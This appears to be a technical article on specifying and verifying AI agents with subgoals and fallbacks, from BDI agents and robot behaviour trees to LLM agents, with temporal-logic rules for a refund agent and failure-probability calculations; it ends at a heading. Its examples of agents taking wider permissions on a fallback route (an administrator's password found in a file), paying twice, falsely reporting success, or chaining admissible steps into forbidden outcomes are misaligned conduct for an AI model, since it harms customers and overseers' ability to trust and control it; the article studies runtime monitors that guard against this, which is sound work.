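# Verifying AI agents that split goals into subgoals and fall back on alternatives

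## How agents use subgoals and fallbacks

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly acting and observing the result. It may steer a robot through a warehouse, fill in forms on a website or edit a company's files. Many agents split a large goal into subgoals, smaller goals that together achieve it. Many also have fallbacks, alternatives that they try after a plan or an action fails. The pattern goes back at least to the 1980s. It appears in classical agent programs, in the control software of robots and video-game characters, and in recent agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

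Fallbacks make an agent less likely to fail, but they also increase the number of ways it can behave. Anyone deciding whether such an agent is fit for use therefore needs to know how it chooses its next step, especially after something goes wrong.

### The "go home" agent

*On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) illustrates the pattern with an agent that has one goal, to go home, and three plans for reaching it. The train plan applies when a train is imminent. Its steps are to walk to the station, check that the train is on time, catch it, and walk home at the other end. The bicycle plan applies when it is not raining and the agent has a bicycle, and its only step is to cycle home. The bus plan always applies, and its steps are to walk to the stop, check that buses are running, catch one, and walk home.

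Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents take their name from philosophical work on human intention, but in software the terms have simpler meanings. Beliefs are stored data, such as "it is raining", desires are the current goals, and intentions are the plans under way. A programmer writes a library of plans in advance, and each plan specifies the goal it serves, a condition for its use, and a list of steps, called the body. The code that raises a goal doesn't name a plan, so the programmer can later add another plan, such as taking a taxi, without changing the existing code.

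The program then runs this cycle:

1. A goal arrives, either from outside or from a plan that is already running.
2. The program searches the library for plans that serve this goal. These are the relevant plans, here all three.
3. It tests each relevant plan's condition against its beliefs. The plans that pass are the applicable ones. If it is raining and no train is due, only the bus plan passes.
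4. It selects one applicable plan (platforms differ in how) and runs the body step by step. A step is either an action or a subgoal, and a subgoal starts the same cycle one level down.
5. If a step fails, the whole plan fails. The program has recorded that plan as tried. It goes back to the conditions, tests them again, and selects an applicable plan that it has not yet tried. If none remains, the goal has failed.

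Winikoff and Cranefield describe three runs. In the first, a train is due and on time, and the agent takes it. In the second, the agent reaches the station and finds the trains delayed, so the train plan fails at its second step. Rain rules out the bicycle, so the agent turns to the bus. The third run starts in the rain with no train due. The agent chooses the bus, meets a bus strike, and then cycles home because the rain has since stopped. The bicycle plan was not applicable when this run began, and the agent finds it only because it rechecks the conditions after each failure.

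The record of tried plans matters just as much, because without it a program that raises the goal again after every failure might choose the same plan and fail in the same way forever. Not every BDI platform has this cycle built in. Jason, a widely used one, raises a failure event and leaves the programmer to write a plan for it. 2APL lets the programmer write rules that turn a failed plan into a different one. Both are more flexible, but they make the agent harder to check because its behaviour after a failure depends on what each programmer wrote.

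### The goal-plan tree

The library is easier to survey as a tree. The goal "go home" is at the top, with a branch down to each of its three plans. The train plan has four steps below it, the bicycle plan has one, and the bus plan has four.

Researchers call this goal-plan tree an "and-or" tree because a goal is achieved if any one of its plans succeeds (train or bicycle or bus), while a plan succeeds only if all of its steps do (walk to the station and check the train and catch it and walk home). In a larger agent, some steps are subgoals with their own plans, so layers of "or" and "and" alternate down to the actions.

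The tree also shows how far a failure spreads. A failure can stop at any goal on the way up, provided another plan for that goal works. Suppose the programmer replaces the action "catch train" with a subgoal that has two plans, buying a ticket from the machine and buying one on board. If the machine is broken, only that plan fails, and the agent tries to buy a ticket on board. If the conductor sells no tickets either, the subgoal fails and so does the train plan. The agent then considers the bicycle or the bus.

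### Sequence and fallback nodes in robots

Game developers arrived at much the same structure when they programmed non-player characters, and roboticists adopted it from them. Ingrand (2025) describes this structure, the behaviour tree, in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*. The root sends out a regular signal called a tick, which parent nodes pass on to their children. A child returns success, failure or running, which is used for actions that take time, such as moving an arm. A sequence node ticks its children from left to right and fails as soon as one fails, so it acts as an "and". A fallback node also ticks its children from left to right, but it acts as an "or" because it succeeds as soon as one succeeds and fails only when all have failed. Other nodes wrap a single child and change its result or repeat it, for instance until it succeeds.

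A programmer could write the "go home" agent as a fallback node over three sequences, train, bicycle and bus, each beginning with a check of its condition, but it would not behave quite like the BDI version. In the run with the bus strike, an ordinary fallback node would have skipped the bicycle because of the rain, failed with the bus, and then given up even though the rain had stopped, because it does not go back to a child that has already failed. A reactive fallback node starts again from the leftmost child at every tick while an action is running, so the agent would leave the bus queue for its bicycle as soon as the rain stopped, before the bus sequence had failed.

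Real trees mix these parts freely. Nav2, a popular navigation system for robots, ships with a default tree that Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough* explains node by node. The main branch computes a path, recomputes it up to once a second, and drives the robot along it. If either step fails and clearing the relevant obstacle map could help, the tree clears the map and tries the step once more. If that is not enough, a recovery branch works through four measures in turn: clearing both maps, turning about 90 degrees on the spot, waiting five seconds, and backing up 30 centimetres. After any measure that works, the robot tries to navigate again. If it gets stuck again, the tree moves on to the next measure, for up to six retries in all. The four measures change the robot's situation or its maps so that the same action is more likely to succeed next time, rather than providing another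 way to reach the destination.

### Language models that write their own subgoals

In both of these designs, a person wrote every plan before the agent ran, but an LLM agent can write its plans as it runs. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a harness. The model proposes actions, and the harness is ordinary software that carries them out, returns the results, and handles tasks such as memory and error recovery.

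LLM agents can still use an and-or tree. *ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for household tasks in which each node is an LLM with one subgoal. At every turn, the LLM can act, reason in text, or expand the tree. To expand it, the LLM writes a list of new subgoals and chooses a sequence, fallback, or parallel node to join them. A parallel node runs all its children and goes by majority vote. Each new subgoal then gets its own LLM node. On 100 tasks in a simulated home, the system reached the full goal 61% of the time. ReAct, a common method in which the model does the whole task in one long transcript, reached it 31% of the time with the same model and the same memory for where objects are. The gap reflects the whole design, including the shorter context for each subgoal, and not just the fallback nodes.

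In *STRUCTUREDAGENT*, Lobo, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the harness more control. Their web-browsing agent keeps an explicit AND/OR tree in code and calls the LLM only for local jobs, such as expanding a node or ranking the alternatives under an OR node. For example, if the task is to find a well-rated vegan brownie recipe and note it down, the root is an AND node with three children: search, select a recipe, and note it. The second child is an OR node with two candidate recipes. If both candidates fail, the harness can ask the LLM to repair the node with new children, up to a fixed number of revisions. After that, it discards the node, drops the now pointless step of noting the recipe, and passes the failure up to the root, which may also be repaired. On 630 tasks from the WebArena benchmark, the agent succeeded in about 53%, against 46% for the best competing agent. All of the gain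 came from the shopping and Reddit tasks; on maps and GitLab, the agent was a point behind.

Many agents in everyday use have a looser structure. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on its Claude models, the model writes a task list for most work with several steps, if the session includes the tools for it. According to Anthropic, each item goes from pending to in progress to completed, or the model deletes it. There is no status for a failed item, so what happens after a failure depends on what the model writes next. This makes the agent harder to check, because there is no complete tree to inspect before the run starts.

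### Five responses to a failure

In all these systems, an agent can respond to a failure in five ways. It can retry the same action, such as checking the timetable display again if it was blank. It can switch to another plan, such as taking the bus. It can return to a parent goal. If "go home" was only a step towards "sleep somewhere tonight", the agent can book a hotel instead. It can make a new plan that is not in the library, such as asking a colleague for a lift. Or it can stop and report that it will not get home.

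When a plan fails in the standard belief-desire-intention (BDI) cycle, the agent tries another plan for the same goal. If none is left, it returns to the parent goal, and it stops when the top goal has run out of plans. Behaviour trees add the option of retrying. Agents rarely made new plans in the past, but LLMs have made this easy.

The right response to a failure depends on the error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) classifies failures of tool calls, the requests an LLM agent makes to use outside software. After a temporary fault, such as a server that is briefly unavailable, the agent should repeat the call. If the error names a wrong value, the agent should correct it and call again, which is in effect a very small new plan. If the agent lacks permission, neither step will help, and it should stop and tell the user. Other errors have no single right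 response. If a file is missing, for example, the agent may need to try another path, use another command or report the problem.

Models do not reliably make these distinctions on their own. When Woo and colleagues left a temporary error in the transcript without comment, five of six open models retried the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never did. The models tested were fairly small, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, and leading models may well do better.

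### What the frameworks do by default

Developers usually build the harness on a framework, and the framework's defaults determine much of what happens after a failure. The table gives the defaults documented in Pydantic's *Retries*, LangChain's reference pages, Google's *Reflect and Retry plugin for ADK* (Agent Development Kit) and Strands Agents' *Retry Strategies*.

| Framework | What follows a failure | On without set-up? | Default limit | After the last failure |
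|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pydantic | The model gets the error and writes the tool call again | Yes | 1 retry per tool | The run ends with an error |
| LangChain | Code repeats the tool call, after about 1 and then 2 seconds | No, an add-on | 2 retries | The model gets the error |
| Google | The model gets the error with guidance and tries again | No, an add-on | 3 retries per tool | The plugin raises an error |
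| Strands Agents | Code repeats a model call that the provider refused for overload, after waits that double from 4 seconds | Yes | 5 retries | The framework raises an error |

"Retry" can mean two different things. LangChain and Strands Agents repeat the same call in code, without involving the model. Pydantic and Google pass the error to the model, which may repeat the call or make a different one. Pydantic lists five layers of an agent run where retries can happen, each with its own settings, and says that confusing these layers is the usual reason a run retries far more or far less than its developer expected.

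A small retry limit can also allow many failures. Pydantic's framework counts failures separately for each tool and resets the count whenever that tool succeeds, so a tool that alternates between failing and succeeding can fail many times in one run without exceeding a limit of one retry. Many faults, however, are never retried, because an unexpected exception inside a tool ends the run unless the developer has provided for it.

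Other frameworks leave more to the model. Woo and colleagues report that the OpenAI Agents SDK turns a tool's exception into a message for the model, and Claude Code lets the developer attach extra context to a failed call. In October 2026 they looked for controlled evaluations of such failure handlers and found none, so developers mostly rely on defaults whose effect nobody has measured.

### Failing in the world

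Hierarchical planners, an older family of AI programs, also break goals down through alternative methods, and their trees look the same as those of BDI agents. But planners search before acting, so when an option leads nowhere, they can back out and try another without having changed the world. Winikoff and Cranefield stress that a BDI agent learns that a plan fails by carrying it out and failing. Suppose a goal has two plans, one with the actions a, b and c, the other with d and e. A planner compares the two before acting. An agent may carry out a, fail at b, and then carry out d and e with the effects of a still in place.

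The fallback thus starts from wherever the failed plan left off. The agent that cycles home after the bus strike has already walked to the bus stop, and if its bicycle is still at the office, the condition "have bicycle" was poorly written. Choi and colleagues make the same objection to LLM methods that explore a tree of actions and return to an earlier state when a branch goes badly. A simulator allows that, but in a real kitchen a sliced apple stays sliced. Web agents can undo slightly more, but a browser's back button does not cancel an order. Checking each plan on its own is therefore not enough, because a plan that works as a first choice may do harm as a fallback.

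There are three ways to check such an agent: testing, proof and monitoring. In testing, the agent is run in chosen situations and its traces, the recorded sequences of actions and results, are judged. A proof shows before deployment that no run of a model of the agent can violate a stated property. The property is usually written in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. In monitoring, a second program compares the trace with the agent's requirements while the agent runs.

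## Stating what the agent must and must not do

Testing, proof and monitoring all compare an agent's behaviour with a statement of what that behaviour should be. "It must reach its goal" is a poor statement for an agent with fallbacks, as Winikoff and Cranefield show with an agent that controls traffic lights. The agent might reach a goal by turning every light at a junction green, which would be plainly wrong. If it has to route cars from A to B and an accident has blocked a key bridge between them, the right behaviour is to fail.

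A run is successful if it reaches its goal and correct if it satisfies the specification, whether or not it reaches the goal. Each fallback gives the agent another way to succeed, but some fallbacks may be ones that nobody would have approved.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, measured the gap on recorded customer-service conversations from the τ²-bench benchmark, which scores only the final state of the database. By that score, Claude 3.7, an older model, completed 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, in all four of its attempts. When Xiao and colleagues also required that no attempt break any of the policy rules they had formalised (37 in all), the figure fell to zero in every domain. Much of the drop comes from one rule, which forbids the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn. The model broke it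 in 97% to 99% of its otherwise successful runs. That is a much smaller fault than an unapproved refund, but a count of violations gives both the same weight, so whoever writes the specification should also record which rules matter most.

### Safety, liveness and the order of events

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the agent paying a refund without approval. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every customer who asks for a refund getting an answer. A useful specification needs both kinds, because an agent could satisfy this safety property by doing nothing and this liveness property by instantly telling everyone "yes".

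A run violates a safety property at a definite step, and nothing the agent does later can undo the violation. A liveness property has no such step, because the agent might still give the answer. Xiao and colleagues therefore treat an unmet liveness duty as pending while the session lasts, and as violated only if the session ends before the agent fulfills it.

Many important rules concern the order of events. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans medical evacuation flights. The agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list so that a free-text note mentions ammunition, and sends the aircraft across. Each action is admissible on its own, but the result is that ammunition is flown under medical protection.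 A list of forbidden actions would miss this violation, so the specification has to describe whole traces.

Linear temporal logic is a common notation for doing so, and the version for finite traces suits agents because their runs end. It starts from simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the agent calls the refund tool", "the amount is at most $42" or "the caller holds this permission". Besides the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), it has four operators:

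- `G p`: p holds at this step and every later one.
- `F p`: p holds at this step or some later one.
- `X p`: there is a next step, and p holds there.
- `p U q`: q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that.

In Xiao and colleagues' system, each step is one agent action, together with its result if the action is a tool call. `X` therefore refers to the agent's next action.

Here are three rules for an agent that pays refunds:

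- `G(refund → amount ≤ 42)`: no refund ever exceeds $42. If the agent proposes $50, the rule fails for good, and a monitor can block the call before it takes effect.
- `G(refund → F confirm)`: after every refund, the agent sends a confirmation sooner or later.
- `¬refund U approved`: the agent pays no refund until it has approval.

"Until" in this logic requires the approval to arrive at some point, so an agent that rightly turns down a request would violate the last formula. The usual remedy is a weaker operator, `p W q`, which also accepts runs in which q never happens, as long as p holds throughout. The difference is easy to miss because "no refund until approval" can mean either in English.

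A specification can also list what is allowed. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy is a pattern of permitted tool-call sequences, and the agent may make a call only if the calls so far, plus the new one, form the beginning of a permitted sequence. The developer must therefore provide for every fallback in advance, and a plan that the model invents during the run is blocked unless it fits the pattern. Temporal rules allow a new plan unless it breaks one of them, which gives the agent more room to recover but relies more on the rule writers to anticipate what should be forbidden.

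### A contract for each subgoal

Each subgoal needs its own contract, because rules for the whole agent do not determine whether one plan is a suitable replacement for another. In engineering, a contract states what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Xiao and colleagues write such contracts for a whole agent. In one such contract, the agent might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and guarantee that refunds stay within the authorised limit.

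The same form fits a single subgoal. Suppose the refund agent has a subgoal "return the money" with three plans: refund the customer's card, make a bank transfer, or issue store credit. Its contract could be:

- It may assume that the policy service has approved the refund and its amount, and that no earlier payment for this order has gone through or is under way.
- It must deliver the approved sum to the customer, once, with a payment reference. If it fails, it must report whether any money has moved or whether this is unknown.
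- It must leave unchanged the order, the customer's saved payment details and the agent's own permissions.

Strictly speaking, the guarantee includes what must stay unchanged, but this is worth stating on its own line because developers easily forget it and later plans depend on it.

Every fallback must meet the same contract as the plan it replaces, because whoever wrote the later steps did not know which plan would run. If the next step emails the payment reference to the customer, any plan that returns no reference will break it. A fallback must work under at least the conditions the original plan was required to handle, and deliver at least the same results.

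By this test, the bank transfer is acceptable, but store credit is not because it delivers no money. To allow store credit, the developer can widen the contract to "in a form that the customer has accepted" and make the agent ask first, or move store credit further up the tree and treat it as a different outcome under the parent goal.

Assumptions need more care in a fallback than in a first choice. If the card refund timed out, the money may already be on its way, so it is no longer safe to assume before the bank transfer that no payment is pending. The contract therefore also covers failure, requiring the card plan to pass on what is known about the money. Assumptions can also expire. The evacuation agent of Kekatos and colleagues may launch a flight only if it received clearance within a set period beforehand. Similarly, an approval that was valid when the card plan began may have expired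 by the time the bank plan starts.

A run satisfies a contract if the guarantee holds or if the assumption fails. Xiao and colleagues use this to separate the agent's faults from those of its environment. But if a developer writes "the payment service always answers" as an assumption, every run in which the service does not answer satisfies the contract, whatever the agent does next. The fallbacks exist for those runs, so the assumptions should never rule out a failure that a fallback is meant to handle.

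### What recovery itself needs

Five further properties concern the agent's recovery as a whole, and nearly every agent with fallbacks needs them.

The first requirement is a limit on attempts. In the standard belief-desire-intention (BDI) cycle, the record of tried plans provides this limit. An LLM that writes its own plans has no such record unless the harness keeps one, so the specification should set a maximum number of attempts for the whole run.

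The agent must also not gain wider permissions on the second route. If it may refund at most $100 to a card, it must not send $150 by bank transfer instead. It also must not use an administrator's password it finds in a file.

The agent must not repeat an effect. A payment that timed out may have gone through, so an agent that then pays by another route can pay the customer twice. This requirement belongs in the specification, although how to meet it in practice is a separate subject.

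The agent's final report must be true. A person has the chance to step in when the agent reports a failure, but not when it fails silently by reporting success or a false result. The agent must also be able to answer "I don't know whether the payment went through", or it will have to guess.

Finally, recovery needs a defined stopping state. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simpler setting, in which an LLM writes a formal planning problem, a set of checks finds faults, and the LLM repairs them. The loop stops when all checks pass, when three attempts have failed, when a new attempt is identical to the previous one, or when the checks produce no concrete advice. With GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, on one set of 60 problems, half the runs passed, 32% used up their attempts, and 18% stopped because the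 model had returned the same text again. With only a limit on attempts, some of those last runs would have continued to no purpose.

### A refund agent, specified in full

The refund agent from the contract above can now have a complete specification. It handles one request about one order. Its first choice is the card refund, and its two fallbacks are the bank transfer and store credit. The formulas use these terms:

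- `pay`: the agent calls any of the three payment tools. `credit`: it calls the one for store credit.
- `approved`: the policy service approves the refund. `agreed`: the customer has accepted store credit.
- `clear`: a status check confirms that no payment for this order has gone through or is under way.
- `paid`: a payment tool or a status check confirms that a payment has gone through.
- `handover`: the agent passes the case to a person.
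- `say_paid`, `say_unpaid`, `say_unknown`: the three possible final reports. `report` stands for any of them.

A status check that times out makes neither `clear` nor `paid` true. The specification assumes that any result the policy service or the status check returns is correct, but not that they always return a result.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Approval comes before any payment. | `¬pay W approved` |
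| Every payment is within the approved amount, goes to the customer's own account, and uses only permissions granted at the start. | `G(pay → (within_amount ∧ own_account ∧ granted))` |
| Store credit needs the customer's agreement first. | `¬credit W agreed` |
| A clear status check comes before the first payment call, and another before each further one. | `(¬pay W clear) ∧ G(pay → X(¬pay W clear))` |
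| The run has at most 4 payment calls and 30 actions. | `G(payments ≤ 4 ∧ actions ≤ 30)` |
| The agent reports "paid" only after confirmation, and never "unknown" after confirmation. | `(¬say_paid W paid) ∧ G(paid → G ¬say_unknown)` |
| The agent reports "not paid" only after a clear status check that follows its last payment call. | `(¬say_unpaid W clear) ∧ G(pay → X(¬say_unpaid W clear))` |
| An approved refund leads to a confirmed payment or a handover. | `G(approved → F(paid ∨ handover))` |
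| The run ends with a report, and nothing follows it. | `F report ∧ G(report → ¬X true)` |

The status check before the first payment is needed because an earlier run may have crashed just after paying. In the last row, `¬X true` means there is no next step. Every correct run ends with a report, so a payment call is never the final action and `X` always has a step to refer to. The limit of 30 actions also gives the two "eventually" duties a deadline, because an agent that has taken 30 actions without a report can no longer satisfy the specification.

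Three runs show how the rules work together. In the first, the bank declines the card refund, a status check shows that no refund went through, and the agent makes a bank transfer. It reports "paid" once the transfer is confirmed. This run is successful and correct. In the second, the card refund times out and the agent makes the bank transfer at once. The customer has the money, so the run is successful. It is incorrect even if the card refund never arrives, because the agent paid again without confirming that it wouldn't. In the third, both the card refund and the status check time out, so the agent hands the case to a person and reports "unknown". This run is correct, but it is unsuccessful because the agent did not return the money.

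The table does not specify the order of the three payment routes, so if the card has expired, the agent can go straight to the bank transfer. An agent that hands every approved request to a person would also meet the table's requirements, so the owner also needs a target for the success rate.

### Translating rules from ordinary language

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, and some rules cannot be written as formulas. "Be courteous", for example, does not correspond to any tool call. *VIGIL* (2026), which uses an LLM to turn an agent's written policy into temporal rules, instructs the LLM to mark a rule "Unsupported" if it cannot tie the rule to the actions and terms it has been given. Xiao and colleagues left out rules that depend on facts in the company's database. *Sapien* allows conditions in plain language and has an LLM judge them, which covers more rules but makes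 the verdict less certain.

LLMs can translate the rest, but not always correctly. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. Their main figure comes from one benchmark, where only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations kept the intended meaning. They also point out that a checker can pass an unsafe plan if the formula is wrong.

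The figure comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) and is a weak guide to the present problem. GPT-4o scored 24.8% without special training, and Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after training on the task. Both models are now old. The task also differed from translating rules of conduct, since the models had to write planning problems in PDDL, a language for describing a starting situation and a goal, such as a stack of blocks to rearrange. Many of the errors arose because the models declared types of object that the given planning domain did not have. The lasting lesson is that a planner would have accepted most of GPT-4o's wrong problems, because 94.4% of all the problems it wrote were solvable.

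Newer models have largely closed that gap. Rosa and colleagues tested about 60 problems from the same benchmark. On the first attempt, without an example, GPT-5.5 preserved the meaning in 93% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 in 97%. Opus reached 100% after repair. However, the descriptions in such benchmarks are close to the formal text, unlike real policies.

Temporal rules remain harder. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate each of 15 requirements from real software documents five times. The best, GPT-5.2, was right 83% of the time on a single attempt, and the weakest, GPT-5 mini, 63%. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) used 5,900 sentences paired with formulas. Without examples, Opus 4.7 got 68% right and GPT-5.5 63%,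 and accuracy fell as the formulas grew more complex. Bayat and colleagues generated the formulas at random, so many are more complex than a company rule would be. Yet Opus got only 48% right on instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions, where the model also had to match words to places.

Well-formed formulas often don't have the intended meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports on a specialised system whose formulas were well formed 94% of the time but had the intended meaning only 28% of the time.

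Even the best of these rates is too low for a whole specification. If a model had an 83% chance of translating each of the nine rows in the refund table correctly, and its errors were independent, it would get all nine right about 19% of the time. In practice the errors cluster. Two of Newcomb and Ochoa's 15 requirements accounted for many of the errors, and one of them had the form "manual override is allowed except under conditions E and H". The models tended to write "if neither E nor H holds, override is allowed". The requirement was meant to forbid override when E or H holds, but that formula places no restriction on those cases. Only 17% of the six models' attempts at this requirement were correct. Refund policies contain many such exceptions. "Refunds are allowed except on sale items" must become `G(refund → ¬sale_item)`, because a formula that begins "if it is not a sale item" would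 still allow refunds on sale items.

A developer can catch many of these errors before relying on the formulas. The pipeline in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) first splits the policy into numbered requirements, so that a missing one is easy to spot. It then gives each formal rule to a translator that has not seen the original wording, and compares the translator's description with the original. Bayat and colleagues turn each formula back into English by fixed grammatical rules and ask the user to confirm it. Xiao and colleagues also test whether all the contracts can hold at the same time, which exposes contradictory rules.

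Asking another LLM whether a translation is faithful is less dependable. When Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of their LLM critic's verdicts by hand, they agreed with 13. An easier and more reliable test is to write down a few traces with indisputable verdicts, such as the three refund runs above, and check whether the formulas give the same verdicts. The traces should include one that breaks each exception in the policy.

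## Calculating how far fallbacks lower the chance of failure

To set a realistic target for an agent's success rate, we need to estimate how much its fallbacks contribute. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated this for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents and found that fallbacks greatly lower the chance of failure. But the basic result assumes that another plan is always available, that the plans fail independently, and that the agent notices every failure.

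### From one action to a whole tree

Winikoff and Cranefield use a regular goal-plan tree. Every goal has j plans. A plan at the lowest level is a single action, and every higher plan has k subgoals with one action before, between and after them, which makes k + 1 actions. The depth d is the number of layers of goals. If each action fails with probability a, independently of the others, the rest follows:

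- A lowest-level plan fails with probability `P(0) = a`.
- A goal fails only if all its plans fail, so `G(d) = P(d−1)^j`. Without fallbacks the agent picks one plan and the goal fails with it, so `G(d) = P(d−1)`.
- A plan succeeds only if all its actions and subgoals succeed, so `P(d) = 1 − (1 − a)^(k+1) × (1 − G(d))^k`.

Suppose j and k are both 3 and each action fails 5% of the time. A goal at depth 1 has three single-action plans and fails with probability 0.05³, or about 0.01%. A plan one level up has four actions and three of these goals, and it fails 18.6% of the time. The goal above it has three such plans, so it fails with probability 0.186³, or 0.64%. Without fallbacks, the same goal needs all seven actions to succeed, and it fails 30% of the time.

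| Depth | Actions needed if nothing fails | Goal fails, no fallbacks | Goal fails, with fallbacks | With fallbacks, but a 5% chance at each attempt that no plan applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 0.01% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 7 | 30% | 0.64% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 25 | 72% | 0.81% | 12.8% |
| 4 | 79 | 98% | 0.86% | 16.5% |

Without fallbacks, failure becomes almost certain as the tree grows, because all 79 actions must succeed. With fallbacks, the chance of failure levels off just below 0.9% as the tree gets deeper, because each subgoal fails so rarely that it adds little to the failure rate of the plan above it.

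Almost all of the 18.6% comes from the plan's own four actions. At least one of them would fail 18.5% of the time even if the subgoals never did, because fallbacks lower in the tree do not protect actions directly in a plan. A developer can therefore greatly lower the chance of failure by turning a risky action into a subgoal with several plans, as in the earlier example of buying a train ticket from a machine or on board. Making actions more reliable also reduces failure by a larger factor when there are fallbacks. If each action fails 1% of the time instead of 5%, the chance of failure at depth 4 falls from 98% to 55% without fallbacks, and from 0.86% to 0.006% with them.

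### When no plan applies

An agent can't use a fallback whose condition doesn't hold, so Winikoff and Cranefield add a probability n that no untried plan is applicable when the agent looks for one. If P is the chance that a plan fails, a goal with one untried plan fails with probability `F(1) = n + (1 − n) × P`. With i untried plans, the probability is `F(i) = n + (1 − n) × P × F(i−1)`, because the goal fails if no plan is applicable, or if the agent tries a plan that fails and the rest of the search fails too.

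The last column of the table gives the result for n = 5%. Most of the added failures come from the first attempt. If no plan applies when a goal arises, the goal fails at once, so every goal fails at least 5% of the time however many plans the library holds. If every goal started with a plan that applied, and the 5% affected only later attempts, the chance of failure at depth 4 would be 2.8% rather than 16.5%.

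In the "go home" agent, the bus plan has no condition, so at least one plan applies at the start. If the agent saves the bus for last, it will have an applicable plan at every attempt. The constant 5% is a simplification, since an agent is more likely to have no applicable plan when it has one plan left than when it has three.

### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying the plans' failure probabilities is valid only if the plans fail independently. Often one event disables several of them, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. If the refund agent's card refund and bank transfer go through the same payment service, an outage stops both. If the agent has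 misread the order number, every plan will refund the wrong order.

A simple model splits each plan's failure probability P into two parts. A share s comes from a cause that makes all j plans fail together, and the rest is independent between plans. The goal then fails with a probability of about `s × P + ((1 − s) × P)^j`.

For the goal at depth 2, P is 18.6%. If a tenth of that has a shared cause, the goal fails 1.86% of the time from the shared cause and another 0.47% because all three plans fail separately. The total is 2.3%, compared with 0.64% if the plans failed independently. A fourth plan would only lower the total to 1.9%, and no number of plans could bring it below 1.86%. Halving the shared part would lower it to 1.5% with only three plans. Once an agent has a few fallbacks, it is usually better to look for what they have in common, such as a server, a password or a belief, than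 to add another.

Faults that affect every alternative are also likely to make up a larger fraction of the faults left after testing. In *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA on flight-control software, Melliar-Smith (1983) distinguished random coding slips from design errors that affect every alternative and the tests as well. Testing finds most of the slips but misses many of the design errors, and showing that few design errors remain is hard. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that alternatives fail independently at the very low failure rates such software needs.

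### Programs and models that fail together

Some engineers hoped to make failures independent by having several people write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in 1984. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding, from radar echoes, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if they had failed independently. Several students had made the same mistakes without communicating. For example, when testing whether three points lie on a line, more than one checked for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees.

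*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents such as Claude Code and Codex and found much the same result. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed the acceptance tests. At least two of these failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected. The most common mistake, which appeared across agents and programming languages, was to compute the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them.

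Redundancy still lowered the average failure rate, from 387 inputs per million for single programs to 131 for majority votes among three programs. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it.

How much fallbacks help depends on where they come from. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs by twelve models, most of them small, on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the share fell to 24%. Asking for unconventional solutions made little difference. These percentages do not apply directly to fallbacks, which need only one working alternative,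 whereas a vote needs a majority. Still, an LLM agent that writes its own fallback plan is likely to repeat the misunderstanding that made its first plan fail.

Retrying the same model has a similar limit because some tasks are too hard for it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B, a small and now old model that averages a 27% success rate per try on problems from a mathematics benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard for it, ten tries would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

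Using several models helps, but even a large pool can all fail on the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A system that submits one of their answers can therefore be right on at most 94.8% of these problems, however well it chooses. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would be wrong on only 2.1%. Developers should therefore count how often all their alternatives fail on the same task, rather than compare them two at a time. The 5.2% may be somewhat too high, since a program graded the answers and any error in the answer key would count against all 67 models.

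It is unclear whether better models will fail more independently. On multiple-choice questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree on the same wrong answer. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways. The two studies measured different things, and neither shows how much a particular agent's plans have in common.

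### A fallback needs a check

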